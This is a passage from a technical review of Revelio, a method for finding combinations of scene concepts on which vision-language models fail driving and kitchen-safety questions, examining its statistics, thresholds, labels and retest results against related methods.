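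Each tag applies to the whole picture, so the tags don't specify what is black or what is hanging. Tags are also sometimes wrong, and requiring several at once makes errors more likely. Rezaei and colleagues checked the tagger on 100 butterfly pictures. On average, it found 82% of the tags that belonged, and 87% of the tags it gave were right. If its mistakes on different tags were independent, it would find all three tags on about 55% of the pictures that should have them. On about a third of the pictures it marked with all three, at least one of them would be wrong.

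On Living17, a collection of 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes, the software found 132 failure modes in under five minutes, with *s* set to 30 pictures and *a* to 30 points. Thirty-six had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four. These counts appear to fit the interaction rule, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because the minimum group size and the limit of four tags both favour short sets. On unseen pictures, about 86% of the 132 still showed a drop of at least 25 points, so most were not flukes of the pictures the software had searched.

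PRIME's search is fast because the classifier has already labelled every picture, so the software only has to count to check another set of tags. Revelio requires five new pictures and five new answers for each new combination. But PRIME can find only combinations that occur often enough in an existing collection. If a collection has fewer than 30 pictures of orange minivans in snowy forests, PRIME will not report that combination.

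Minimal sets can still overlap. For wolves, the list includes both "den", with an accuracy of 49%, and "den, hide", with 22%. Neither is redundant, because "den" alone identifies a serious weakness and adding "hide" identifies a much worse one.

Revelio's definition has no condition like PRIME's third one, so any valid set that reaches the threshold counts. The weighted average doesn't apply directly, because the generator draws a new batch of pictures for every combination, so the pictures for "bus stop" don't include those for "bus stop, cloudy". Chaudhary and colleagues describe clear weather as the default, so the first batch may contain no clouds at all. Its failure rate then doesn't limit the second batch's rate, and adding a concept could lower the rate every time.

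Some combinations still include needless concepts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one search listed "bus stop" by itself, and another listed it five times, each with a different addition: cloud, clear sky, a child, a near chain barrier and "on the lane". Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten worst combinations from each search, and Haiku failed on all twenty new pictures for every combination. The bus-stop entries were probably among those retested. If so, Haiku already failed every time with "bus stop" alone, and adding cloud could not raise the failure rate. The list for Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking has the same problem. The five worst combinations from one search all contain Town02 and debris far ahead, and four of them add one more concept.

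The number of failure modes on a list therefore can't be taken as the number of separate weaknesses. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how much the combinations on a list differ by the proportion of concepts that two combinations don't have in common. But "bus stop" and "bus stop, cloudy" have one of two concepts in common, so they count as half different under this measure.

A developer could check for minimality afterwards by dropping one concept at a time and generating new pictures. At twenty pictures for each shorter set, a combination of three concepts would take 60 more answers. The validity rules prevent some of these checks, though. In "cone, far, wet road", the developer can drop "far" or "wet road", but not "cone", because "far" would then have nothing to apply to.

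### When two concepts interact

Two concepts interact if the failure rate with both present differs from what their separate effects would lead us to expect. To measure this, we need a figure for what to expect. Chaudhary and colleagues use

*F*(*A*) + *F*(*B*) − *F*(*A*)*F*(*B*),

where *F*(*A*) is the average failure rate over all the tested combinations that contain *A*. This is the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. It fits a picture in which each concept has its own chance of causing an error, and either error is enough for a wrong answer.

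For Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking, *F* is 24.5% for a far barrier and about 33% for cloud, calculated from the published baseline. The formula gives 49.4% for the two together, but the observed failure rate was higher, at 65.0%. For a traffic cone (17.3%) and a large container nearby (27.0%), the formula gives 39.7%, but the observed rate was only 5.7%.

The baseline is probably too high, however, because the formula counts the model's ordinary errors twice. If a model gets 20% of all pictures wrong, whatever they show, then *F* is 20% for every concept and the formula predicts 36% for every pair. The observed rate would still be 20%, so every pair would seem to reduce errors even though the concepts have no effect. Gemini was wrong on about a fifth of the pictures in these searches, so the distortion could be large.

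*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect code written by language models, avoids the double counting. It starts from performance with none of the conditions, adds the separate effect of each, and treats any remaining difference as interaction. In the imaginary case, this correctly predicts 20% for every pair.

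The same method shows that a combination can be minimal even when its concepts hardly interact. Individually, the three ape tags lower accuracy from 86.2% by about 16, 17 and 13 points. Subtracting all three drops gives 40.1%, close to the observed 41.2%, so the tags' effects seem to add up. This calculation is rough because the 86.2% comes from different pictures, and many pictures with one of the tags also have another. With the orange minivans, by contrast, the single changes had no visible effect, but the combination fooled the classifier 30% of the time.

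The results for Revelio's two pairs hold despite the objection to its formula. The rate for the barrier under cloud is far above the separate rate for either concept, and the rate for the cone and the container is below both separate rates. The second pair's rate may be low because a container two to four metres ahead makes an emergency stop the right answer, however Gemini would have interpreted the cone. But the samples are small, with about 13 wrong answers out of 20 for the first pair and 2 out of 35 for the second. Most of the other pairs that Chaudhary and colleagues list rest on two to four combinations, which the search picked because they looked promising, not to make a fair comparison. A proper test of the cone and the container would need four batches of pictures in the same town and weather: one with neither object, one with only the cone, one with only the container, and one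 with both.

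## What it means to err consistently

Before anyone can count about 13 wrong answers in 20 pictures of a distant barrier under cloud, someone has to decide what the right answers are. Every driving picture in Revelio comes with the same instructions, which tell the model when to choose each of the three actions:

- make an emergency stop, if something is directly in the lane within a few metres
- slow down, if a hazard is visible ahead but isn't immediately in the car's path
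- continue, if the road is clear or any objects are off to the side

### How ranked rules decide the right answer

Chaudhary and colleagues ran simulations beforehand and turned the results into ranked rules for which action is correct, such as "green light: continue". They did this because simulating the outcome of every answer would have made the experiments take two to three times as long. When several rules apply, the highest-ranked one determines the correct action.

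They then checked the rules on 200 scenes by having a simulated car carry out the model's answers. "Slow down" meant braking at half strength and "emergency stop" meant braking at full strength. The table shows the outcome of each answer.

| Correct action | "Continue" | "Slow down" | "Emergency stop" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop (obstacle at 2–4 m) | collision | contact | correct, though the car still makes contact at 2 m |
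| Slow down (obstacle at 15–25 m) | collision | correct | counted as wrong |
| Continue (nothing in the path) | correct | needless stop | needless stop |

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 15 miles per hour, the car covers 6.7 metres per second. If full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, which is typical of a hard stop on a dry road, it needs 2.8 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle two metres away but not one four metres away. At half strength it needs 5.6 metres, so it would hit any "near" obstacle and stop well before any "far" one.

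Chaudhary and colleagues report that the simulation results matched the rules every time, but the simulations they describe omit one error in the table, an emergency stop for a distant obstacle. They count Claude Sonnet 4.6's response to the barrier in fog as this kind of error. A collision could hardly have confirmed that label, because a car that brakes fully 15 metres before a barrier doesn't hit it. The label is based on a judgement that braking so hard is unnecessary.

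The wording of the options makes that judgement less certain. A barrier across the lane 20 metres ahead is in the car's path but not within a few metres, so it doesn't quite fit either of the first two descriptions. A model could recognise the barrier and its distance correctly and still choose the emergency stop, because "not immediately in my path" is an odd description of something that blocks the lane.

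The car in the simulation also decides only once. If the answer is "continue", it never brakes, so it always hits a distant barrier. A real system would process new pictures on the way, and at this speed it would have more than two seconds to correct the answer.

### Braking too little and braking too much

The failure rate counts a crash and a needless stop equally. The model can only err by braking too little when the correct action is an emergency stop, and only by braking too much when it is to continue. Both errors are possible only in scenes where the car should slow down. For a distant barrier, a failure rate of 60% could therefore mean that the model usually drives into the barrier, usually brakes too hard, or does some of each.

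These errors differ greatly in severity. In the simulations, a needless stop ended safely. On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason might be rear-ended, and people wouldn't want to ride in one that did this often. Braking needlessly is still a milder error than driving into a cyclist. The kitchen scenes have the same division between missed hazards and false alarms.

One solution is to report two rates for each combination, one for under-reaction and one for over-caution, which add up to the failure rate. A developer could then set a different threshold for each. The 60% threshold is hard to defend for collisions. If a model drove into cyclists in 40% of the pictures with some combination, that combination would not count as a failure mode. The threshold identifies combinations on which the model is usually wrong, but dangerous errors are unacceptable at far lower rates.

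### Disputed labels can look like consistent errors

In the kitchens, the concepts determine both the question and the correct answer. Revelio has a library of safety rules, each with conditions for the scene. The software finds the rules that a combination satisfies and picks the one whose elements the combination covers best. For example, a rule about broken glass leads to a question about whether the child could get cut, and the correct answer is "yes" if there is glass on the floor. For a scene with only safe objects, the correct answer is that there is no danger.

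Adding a concept can change the question. If a model fails on one combination but passes when a knife is added, the reason may be that the first question was about spills and the second was about cuts. A failure rate in the kitchens therefore applies to a combination paired with one question.

Chaudhary and colleagues reviewed 200 kitchen pictures and found that the model's error rate falls from 10.5% to about 5% without the 11 wrong answers they attribute to faulty images or disputable labels. The disputable labels were for covered outlets near a toddler, which the rules treat as no shock risk. The researchers call the model's warning "a plausible safety judgment" and accept that people could disagree about the label.

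A disputable label distorts a list of failure modes more than it distorts an average score. Random flaws in the pictures scatter errors across many combinations, but a label is assigned to a whole combination. If the model's answer differs from a debatable rule about covered outlets, it will differ on nearly every picture with a covered outlet and a toddler, so the combination will look like an extremely consistent failure. Testing more pictures of that combination can't expose the mistake, because they all get the same label.

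Something similar may have happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 and bus stops. Revelio places all objects, including bus stops, in the lane unless a modifier moves them to the sidewalk. In the published example, Haiku's explanation placed the bus stop on the side, where bus stops normally are. Chaudhary and colleagues classify this as incorrect perception. That may be right, but we can't tell from the consistency of the error whether the model or an odd scene caused it.

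### From single errors to a failure rate

Once each answer is marked right or wrong, the failure rate of a combination *C* is

*f*(*C*) = E[ **1**(the model's answer ≠ the correct answer) ].

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. E is the average over all pictures and questions that the generator could produce for *C*. The combination is a failure mode if *f*(*C*) is at least the threshold τ.

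Nobody can test every possible picture, so Revelio generates *m* of them and uses the share of wrong answers as an estimate. By default *m* is 5 and τ is 60%, so three wrong answers out of five are enough. (The formal definition uses "≥", but the sentence that explains it has "more than". With five pictures, that is the difference between needing three wrong answers and needing four. The published percentages use "≥".)

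The same failure rate can describe two kinds of behaviour. A model might get 60% of the pictures wrong every time and the rest right every time, or it might get each picture wrong on 60% of attempts. In the first case, the pictures probably differ in some way that the combination of concepts doesn't mention, so adding a concept might explain the errors. In the second case, differences between the pictures may not explain the errors. Revelio gets only one answer for each picture, so its failure rates can't distinguish the two cases.

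Five pictures also leave a lot to chance. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of at least three wrong answers out of five is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For a true rate of 30%, this comes to 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 16%. So a combination that the model usually gets right has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing as a failure mode. With ten pictures and the same 60% threshold, the chance falls to about 5%.

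| True failure rate | At least 3 wrong of 5 | At least 6 wrong of 10 | At least 12 wrong of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 16% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 70% | 84% | 85% | 89% |

Extra pictures mainly help to reject combinations that don't belong on the list. They are much less help in detecting a real failure mode with a failure rate of 70%, which a test with twenty pictures would still miss about one time in nine.

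Even if a model gets five out of five answers wrong, the true error rate for that combination could still be below the threshold, because a rate of 55% would produce that result about 5% of the time. Twenty wrong out of twenty is much stronger evidence, because the true error rate would have to be at least 86% to produce that result at least 5% of the time.

### Why the worst results are too bad to be true

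A one-in-six chance of a false alarm might be acceptable for a single combination, but a Revelio search tests 200. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 30% on all of them, and none is a failure mode. About 33 would reach the threshold by chance. Among the ten worst, perhaps one would have five wrong answers out of five, most would have four, and the rest would have three. Their average measured failure rate would be about 73%. On new pictures it would fall to around 30%, even though neither the model nor the combinations had changed.

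The same problem affects any search through many groups. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Eight independent tests of this kind have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), and a search for weak slices may run hundreds or thousands of tests.

Revelio's beam search starts with single concepts, keeps the five most promising, extends each by one concept, and then repeats this with the longer combinations. A combination is promising if its measured failure rate is high and it doesn't overlap too much with those already kept. A chance run of wrong answers can therefore misdirect the search. However, every new combination is tested on new pictures, so those wrong answers don't count toward the failure rates of longer combinations.

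The other search method spends half its budget on beam search and then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the failure rates of untested combinations from the results of tested combinations that share concepts with them, and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then uses a technique called Thompson sampling, in which it draws a plausible set of failure rates from these predictions, uses it to choose the next combination, and refits the model after each test. If this leads the search to areas where true failure rates are high, more of the combinations it tests will be real failure modes, and fewer of its worst results will be flukes.

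### What happened on new pictures

The best evidence on whether the failures were flukes comes from retesting each search's ten worst combinations, with twenty new pictures for each combination. The table gives their average failure rate in the retest.

| Model | Driving, beam search | Driving, Gaussian process | Kitchens, beam search | Kitchens, Gaussian process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
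| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 100% | 100% | 24.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 100% | 100% | 39.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 78% | 96% | 51.5% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 74% | 94% | 25.5% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5% | 98% | 2.17% | 74.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.5% | 100% | 33.5% | 42% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 100% | 100% | 17% | 42.5% |

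The driving results clearly aren't flukes. Of the 80 combinations from the Gaussian-process searches, 79 had a failure rate of at least 80% on the new pictures. Beam search did nearly as well, with 68 of 80 by the published counts. (The true number must be slightly higher. The count for Qwen is nine out of ten, but an average of 99.5% is possible only if all ten were above 80%.)

In the kitchens, only 26 of the 80 combinations from the Gaussian-process searches reached a failure rate of 80%, and only 10 of the 80 from beam search did. The ten combinations that beam search found for Gemini at medium thinking had an average failure rate of 51.5% with a standard deviation of 43 points, so the model must have failed nearly every time on some of them and hardly ever on others.

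Some of this apparent collapse comes from how the lists were filled. Chaudhary and colleagues call all the retested combinations failure modes, but several kitchen searches found fewer than ten. With the Gaussian process, 11 of Sonnet's 200 combinations reached the threshold, as did 9 for Gemini at medium thinking. The other six searches found between one and seven, so the rest of each list of ten must have been combinations that never reached the threshold. Only Sonnet and medium-thinking Gemini had averages that stayed above 60% on new pictures. The kitchen failure modes may therefore have held up better than most of the averages suggest.

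Sonnet's 2.17% with beam search is a different kind of anomaly. If its combinations really had failure rates of about 2%, each would have had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of producing three wrong answers out of five, yet about 8% of the combinations in that search did. Picking the worst of 200 can't explain such a large drop.

The list of combinations makes the result even stranger. Four of the five that Chaudhary and colleagues list for this search are also among the five for Sonnet's Gaussian-process search, which held up at 74.5%. In another of their experiments, every model they tried failed at least 65% of the time on the fifth (an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet). The 2.17% figure also can't be the average for ten combinations with twenty pictures each, because 200 answers give percentages in steps of half a point. Probably something changed between the search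 and the retest, or someone miscalculated. Until this is explained, the figure is poor evidence either for or against these failure modes.

Another experiment seems to show the effect of small samples even more dramatically. Chaudhary and colleagues doubled *m* from five to ten for Gemini at medium thinking, while keeping the total at 1,000 answers. In the kitchens, the share of beam-search combinations that counted as failure modes fell from 24.7% to 0%. (Their main results give 13.2% instead of 24.7% for the same model and settings, although the average failure rate is 19% in both places. A stricter cut-off in one of the tables could explain this, but they don't mention one.)

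The paper attributes the drop to more reliable estimates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of wrong answers over the entire search also fell, from 19% to 0.7%. Testing more pictures of the same combinations makes each estimate steadier, but it doesn't lower the average. The second search must have tested different combinations. It could test only 100 combinations instead of 200, with ten pictures of each, and its 0.7% error rate is even lower than Gemini's 1.8% on randomly chosen kitchen combinations. It seems to have missed the model's weak area, so its 0% doesn't show that the original failures were due to chance.

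The results of the driving searches changed in the same direction, but by less. Failure modes fell from 6.5% to 2% of the combinations with beam search and from 10.5% to 4.5% with the Gaussian process, while the overall share of wrong answers fell by six or seven percentage points. Isolating the effect of sample size would have required testing the same combinations with both numbers of pictures, which is close to what the retest does.

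### Wrong most of the time, or wrong more often than usual

A fixed threshold such as 60% is the same for strong and weak models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 45.1% of the pictures from randomly chosen driving combinations, and 38% of those combinations reached the threshold. A model that got 45.1% of all pictures wrong regardless of what they showed would, by chance alone, get at least three out of five wrong on 41% of the combinations. The same calculation gives 34% for Qwen and 27% for GLM, compared with observed figures of 31% and 27.5%.

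Despite these close matches, the retest confirmed that Haiku does much worse on some combinations of concepts than on others. We can't learn this from the number of failure modes, because a model that always failed on some combinations and never on others could produce similar counts. For a weak model, a long list of failure modes may reflect little more than a high overall error rate.

In the extreme case, a model guesses at random. The driving questions have three possible answers, so it would be wrong on two thirds of the pictures, and every valid driving combination would be a failure mode. The kitchen questions have two possible answers, so its failure rate would be 50%, just below the threshold.

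The alternative is a relative threshold, which compares a group with the model's usual performance. PRIME's requirement that accuracy fall 30 points below the class average is one example. Slice Finder, the software by Chung and colleagues, compares each slice *S* with its counterpart *S*′, which is the rest of the dataset. It measures the difference as an effect size,

φ = √2 × (ψ(*S*) − ψ(*S*′)) / √(σ<sub>*S*</sub>² + σ<sub>*S*′</sub>²),

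where ψ is the average loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, and σ² is the variance of the loss within each group. An effect size of 1 means that the two groups differ by about one standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Slice Finder flags a slice as problematic if its effect size reaches a chosen minimum and the difference is statistically significant. The minimum is needed because, in a large dataset, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant. Slice Finder also leaves out a longer description if a shorter one already qualifies, so it wouldn't list "bus stop, cloudy" after "bus stop".

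Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The average loss was 0.45 for people in professional occupations and 0.41 for men, so professionals were the worse group by absolute loss. But the effect size was larger for men, at 0.28 compared with 0.18 for professionals. The model did nearly as badly on the rest of the dataset as on professionals, while its loss for women, the counterpart to men, was only 0.22. Chung and colleagues point out that when a slice and its counterpart both have unacceptable losses, the model is probably bad overall.

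For Haiku, a relative threshold would separate the bus stops, with a failure rate of 100%, from a combination at 60%, which is only 15 points above Haiku's average. For Gemini at medium thinking, it would include a combination with a failure rate of 40%, which the absolute threshold would miss even though it is about four times the model's 9.5% failure rate on random driving pictures.

A relative threshold has the opposite weakness. If a model fails 70% of the time on every group, no group stands out and the list of problems is empty. Which threshold is better depends on what the list is for. A company deciding whether its car may drive in fog needs to know how often the model will be wrong there, while an engineer deciding what to fix first needs to know where the model does unusually badly. Publishing each combination's failure rate next to the model's average on random combinations would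 serve both.

### Separating failure modes from flukes

The simplest protection is to find combinations with one set of pictures and confirm them with another. This is easier with a generator than with a fixed dataset, where any photograph kept for confirmation can't be used in the search. Revelio's retest of ten combinations takes 200 answers, a fifth of what the search uses.

New pictures also reduce the number of results that the tester has to allow for. The tester chooses the ten combinations before generating the new pictures, so the retest involves ten tests, however many combinations the search tried. A standard way to allow for several tests is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It works as follows for Revelio:

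1. For each combination, calculate the probability of getting at least as many wrong answers as observed if the true failure rate were exactly 60%. This is the *p*-value.
2. Sort the ten *p*-values from smallest to largest.
3. For a false discovery rate of 10%, find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th *p*-value is no more than *k*%, and keep the first *k* combinations.

With 16 wrong answers out of 20, the *p*-value is 5.1%. If all ten combinations do at least that badly, all ten pass, because the limit for the tenth is 10%. If only one stands out, its limit is 1%, so it needs 18 wrong answers. By this standard, all 79 driving combinations that reached 80% in the Gaussian-process searches would count as confirmed. In the kitchens, at most the 26 combinations that reached 80% could pass.

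Slice Finder controls false discoveries during the search with alpha-investing. The software starts with a permitted false-alarm probability, uses up some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. It tests short descriptions and large slices first, because they are more likely to be real problems. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, alpha-investing doesn't need the number of tests to be known in advance, so it suits a user who keeps exploring until they find something interesting.

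Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how much these precautions matter when language models do the searching. They had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a model writing longer recipes for certain dishes in French than in English, and use their own judgement to decide which patterns were real. The researchers then retested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. They estimate that about 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the search method.

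They first tried spending half the budget on searching and half on testing the agents' proposals with new queries. They used a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg based on e-values. An e-value is roughly the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting that a pattern exists. If there is no pattern, the gambler doesn't gain on average, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. With ten proposals and a 10% limit on false discoveries, all ten pass if each has an e-value of at least 10. If only one of the ten passes, it needs an e-value of at least 100.

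This brought false discoveries down to around the target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, avoids a fixed split. It tests each hypothesis in rounds and stops once the evidence is strong enough or a limit is reached, so clear cases need fewer queries. In its basic form, the part that chooses what to test next receives only a coarse indication of the evidence so far, not the model's answers. DISCO averaged about seven confirmed patterns per run, compared with at most four for the agents without statistical control.

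Madras and colleagues include the workshop version of Revelio in a group of work that has not systematically assessed the reliability of its findings. The preprint partly addresses this with a retest, but only of the ten worst combinations from each search. The percentages of failure modes it reports for whole searches, such as 60.5% for Haiku in driving with the Gaussian process, are still based on five pictures per combination.

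*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding weak groups in tasks such as object detection, assumes that a high error rate, even a well-measured one, doesn't prove a failure is systematic. It scores how strongly each input fits a description and checks whether errors become more likely as the fit improves. If a model fails because of fog, it should do worse in thick fog than in thin fog. One version of the check requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between fit and error, significant at the 5% level. Revelio's concepts are either present or absent, so Revelio would need several levels of fog or cloud to run such a check. The check would also reject some systematic failures. For example, if a model handled obstacles at three metres and at twenty but failed at nine, its errors would not rise steadily with distance.

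Testing on new pictures has limits too. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may hold only for the way the test inputs were produced. Revelio's retest used the same generators and rules as its searches, so a badly worded option, a debatable label or an outlet cover that the image model draws too faintly would produce the same "errors" in both.

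## Driving in simulation

In Revelio's driving test, a model receives one picture and chooses to stop hard, slow down or continue. For each combination of concepts, Revelio writes a short program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The program fixes what the combination requires, such as a barrier 15 to 25 metres ahead, and randomises the rest. The CARLA simulator then turns each scene into a picture.

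Chaudhary and colleagues tested five models in eight set-ups, since they ran one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at four levels of thinking. Revelio needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Each search was limited to 1,000 questions, enough to test 200 combinations with five pictures each, and took three to four hours. A search can therefore try about one in 330,000 of the valid driving combinations. As a baseline, Chaudhary and colleagues tested 200 valid combinations picked at random, which is the simplest way to use the 1,000 questions.

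### How beam search picks the next combinations

Beam search starts with single concepts and repeatedly extends the five most promising combinations by one concept. If "promising" meant only a high failure rate, the five places could easily go to five versions of the same weakness. Revelio therefore subtracts a penalty for overlap. The score of a combination *C* is

*V*(*C*) = *f*(*C*) − λ × max *J*(*C*, *C*′),

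where *f* is the measured failure rate and *J* is the Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts two combinations share divided by the number that appear in either. The maximum runs over the combinations *C*′ that already have a place, and λ sets how much overlap costs. Chaudhary and colleagues modelled the formula on a method for ranking documents, which keeps near-duplicates from filling the top of a list of search results.

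Here is one selection step with invented numbers. Suppose λ is 0.5 and four combinations compete for three places.

| Combination | Failure rate | Score once A has a place | Score once A and C have places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: debris far, Town02, cloud | 1.0 | chosen | chosen |
| B: debris far, Town02, wet road | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C: cone, far, wet road | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.60 | chosen |
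| D: debris far, cyclist, fog | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

A ranks first because there is no earlier pick for it to overlap with. B has the next-highest failure rate, but it shares two of four concepts with A, so C ranks second and B third. B also shares "wet road" with C, but only the largest overlap counts. With λ = 0, the order would have been A, B, and then a tie between C and D.

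Chaudhary and colleagues state explicitly that the method assumes a combination that fails often is a good one to extend. This is reasonable when each concept adds errors of its own, but it works badly when concepts cause errors only in combination, as with the small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. Beam search would probably have dropped "orange" and "snowy forest" after the first round, because neither caused errors alone.

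The software also can't have followed the published procedure exactly. About twenty of the thirty driving entries can stand alone, and extending five of them by every other entry gives up to 145 pairs. That would leave little of the search's 200 for triples and none for larger sets. Yet the published results for Gemini include combinations of four and five concepts. Presumably the software tried only some of the possible extensions at each step, so it may never have tested some obvious extensions of the combinations on the list.

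Keeping five combinations per round seems reasonable. For Gemini at medium thinking, searches that kept one, five and ten combinations found 1, 13 and 12 failure modes, respectively. Keeping only one commits the search to a single path very early. Random search found 3, but these counts are too small to rank it against the search that kept one.

### How the Gaussian process picks

Once beam search has used half the budget, the Gaussian-process search represents every combination tested as a row of thirty zeros and ones, with a 1 for each concept that is present. The similarity of two combinations is the number of concepts they share, written *k*(*x*, *x*′) = *x* · *x*′, so combinations that share many concepts get similar predictions. A noise term is included because five pictures give only a rough estimate.

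With this measure of similarity, the Gaussian process is mathematically equivalent to a much simpler model, in which each concept has an uncertain weight and the predicted failure rate of a combination is the sum of its concepts' weights. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the estimated weights from the tests so far are 30 percentage points for far debris and 25 for Town02, each give or take 10, and 5 for fog, give or take 30. The predicted failure rate for an untested scene is then 55% for far debris in Town02 and 35% for far debris in fog.

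Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each weight. A search that always used the best guess would instead choose Town02 and might never test fog. A draw might give 28 for debris, 20 for Town02 and 40 for fog. Debris in fog then scores 68, against 48 for debris in Town02, so Revelio tests far debris in fog. If the model answers correctly, the estimate for fog falls and becomes more certain, and later draws will seldom favour it. Revelio therefore tests uncertain concepts early and quickly drops those that turn out to be harmless.

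Chaudhary and colleagues say they wanted a predictor that could capture complex non-linear effects. A sum of weights cannot represent such effects, such as a cone and a nearby container causing fewer errors together than either does on average. They also tried the RBF kernel, a more flexible measure of similarity that can represent these interactions. Searches using it found 11 failure modes for Gemini at medium thinking, compared with 21 for the simple sum. A search ends with only 200 noisy results about 30 concepts, which is probably too little to learn how pairs interact, so a crude model that learns the separate effects is more useful.

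### A strong model and a weak one

The table compares the three searches on Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking and on Claude Haiku 4.5. A combination counts as a failure mode here if at least three of five answers are wrong.

| Search | Gemini: failure modes out of 200 | Gemini: wrong answers | Haiku: failure modes out of 200 | Haiku: wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3 (1.5%) | 9.5% | 76 (38%) | 45.1% |
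| Beam | 13 (6.5%) | 18.0% | 96 (48%) | 59.6% |
| Gaussian process | 21 (10.5%) | 22.8% | 121 (60.5%) | 71.1% |

The share of wrong answers is the more reliable measure because it includes every picture and doesn't depend on which combinations crossed the threshold. Its rise from 9.5% to 22.8% shows that the search moved towards scenes that are harder for Gemini.

Guided search helps far more on Gemini, the stronger model. Random search needed 333 questions for each failure mode it found in Gemini, while the Gaussian process needed 48. For Haiku, they needed 13 and 8. A developer who wants examples of Haiku's errors hardly needs guided search, since Haiku still failed 88% of the time on new pictures of the ten worst combinations from random search.

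Chaudhary and colleagues report finding three to five times as many failure modes as random search, on average. In driving, the gain depends mostly on the model. The Gaussian process found 5 to 16 times as many as random search for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the four Gemini settings, but fewer than twice as many for Haiku, Qwen and GLM. The 16-fold gain was for Gemini at low thinking, where random search found only two failure modes.

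Gemini's results at four thinking settings also show that an average can miss an improvement. On random combinations, its share of wrong answers was 10.7% with minimal thinking, 7.8% with low, 9.5% with medium and 7.4% with high, so more thinking seems to have helped only a little. But the Gaussian-process search found 37, 32, 21 and 18 failure modes at those settings, so the number roughly halved from minimal to high thinking, with most of the drop coming by the medium setting.

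### What the models got wrong

In one published picture, a large container blocks the lane a few metres ahead of the car, with a chain barrier further on and an overcast sky. Gemini mentioned the barrier and advised slowing down, but ignored the container, which called for an emergency stop. In another, a dumpster blocks the lane and the traffic light is green. Qwen wrongly described the dumpster as being on the sidewalk and advised driving on.

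The worst combinations show a clearer pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues list the top five from each search. For Gemini's four settings and Sonnet, the two guided searches give 50 combinations, and 46 of them include debris, a barrier, a container or a cone 15 to 25 metres away. Of the 50, 31 have a distant obstacle and nothing close to the car, so the correct answer was presumably to slow down.

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the stronger models judge distance badly. They may be right, but the option to slow down fits such scenes poorly, so the wording of the question may have caused some of these errors. The combinations with a nearby container or cyclist are better evidence of a real weakness, because the emergency-stop option fits them exactly.

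Haiku's list is quite different. The five worst results from beam search are single concepts: a bus stop, a near barrier, a cone, a red light and near debris. None of the three options mentions traffic lights, so a model shown a red light at an empty junction has to choose among an object in its lane, a hazard outside its path and a clear road. A consistent "failure" on red lights therefore doesn't show that Haiku would run one, whichever answer the rules prescribe.

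For Gemini at medium thinking, the two guided searches shared none of their top five combinations. Beam search found a distant cone on a wet road (three versions) and far debris behind a nearby container at an intersection (two versions). All five of the Gaussian process's combinations involved far debris in Town02. Both searches began with the same method on the same model, so one search's list can't be a complete account of where a model fails.

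Town02's own role is unclear. It had the highest failure rate of any concept in three of the six set-ups that Chaudhary and colleagues compared. The average failure rate of combinations containing it ranged from 33% for Gemini at medium thinking to 98% for Haiku. But at that Gemini setting, the rate was zero when the scene also contained a distant container, a red light or a police officer. They suggest that the town's appearance makes Gemini more likely to choose "continue" and that a conspicuous object overrides this effect.

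A more mundane explanation is that Town02's average is high partly because of how the search chose scenes. After finding that far debris in Town02 failed, the search tested variations of that scene, and each one raised the town's average. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because the zeros rest on only two or three combinations each. Running the same scenes in Town01 and Town02, with and without debris, would settle the matter and would take a few hundred questions.

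### Do other models fail on the same combinations?

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the other four models on the ten worst combinations each search found for Gemini at medium thinking, with twenty pictures per combination. The table compares each model's failure rate on these combinations with its rate on random ones.

| Model | Random combinations | Gemini's list from beam search | Gemini's list from the Gaussian process |
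| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.8% | 66.3% | 86.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.7% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 90.5% | 88.0% |

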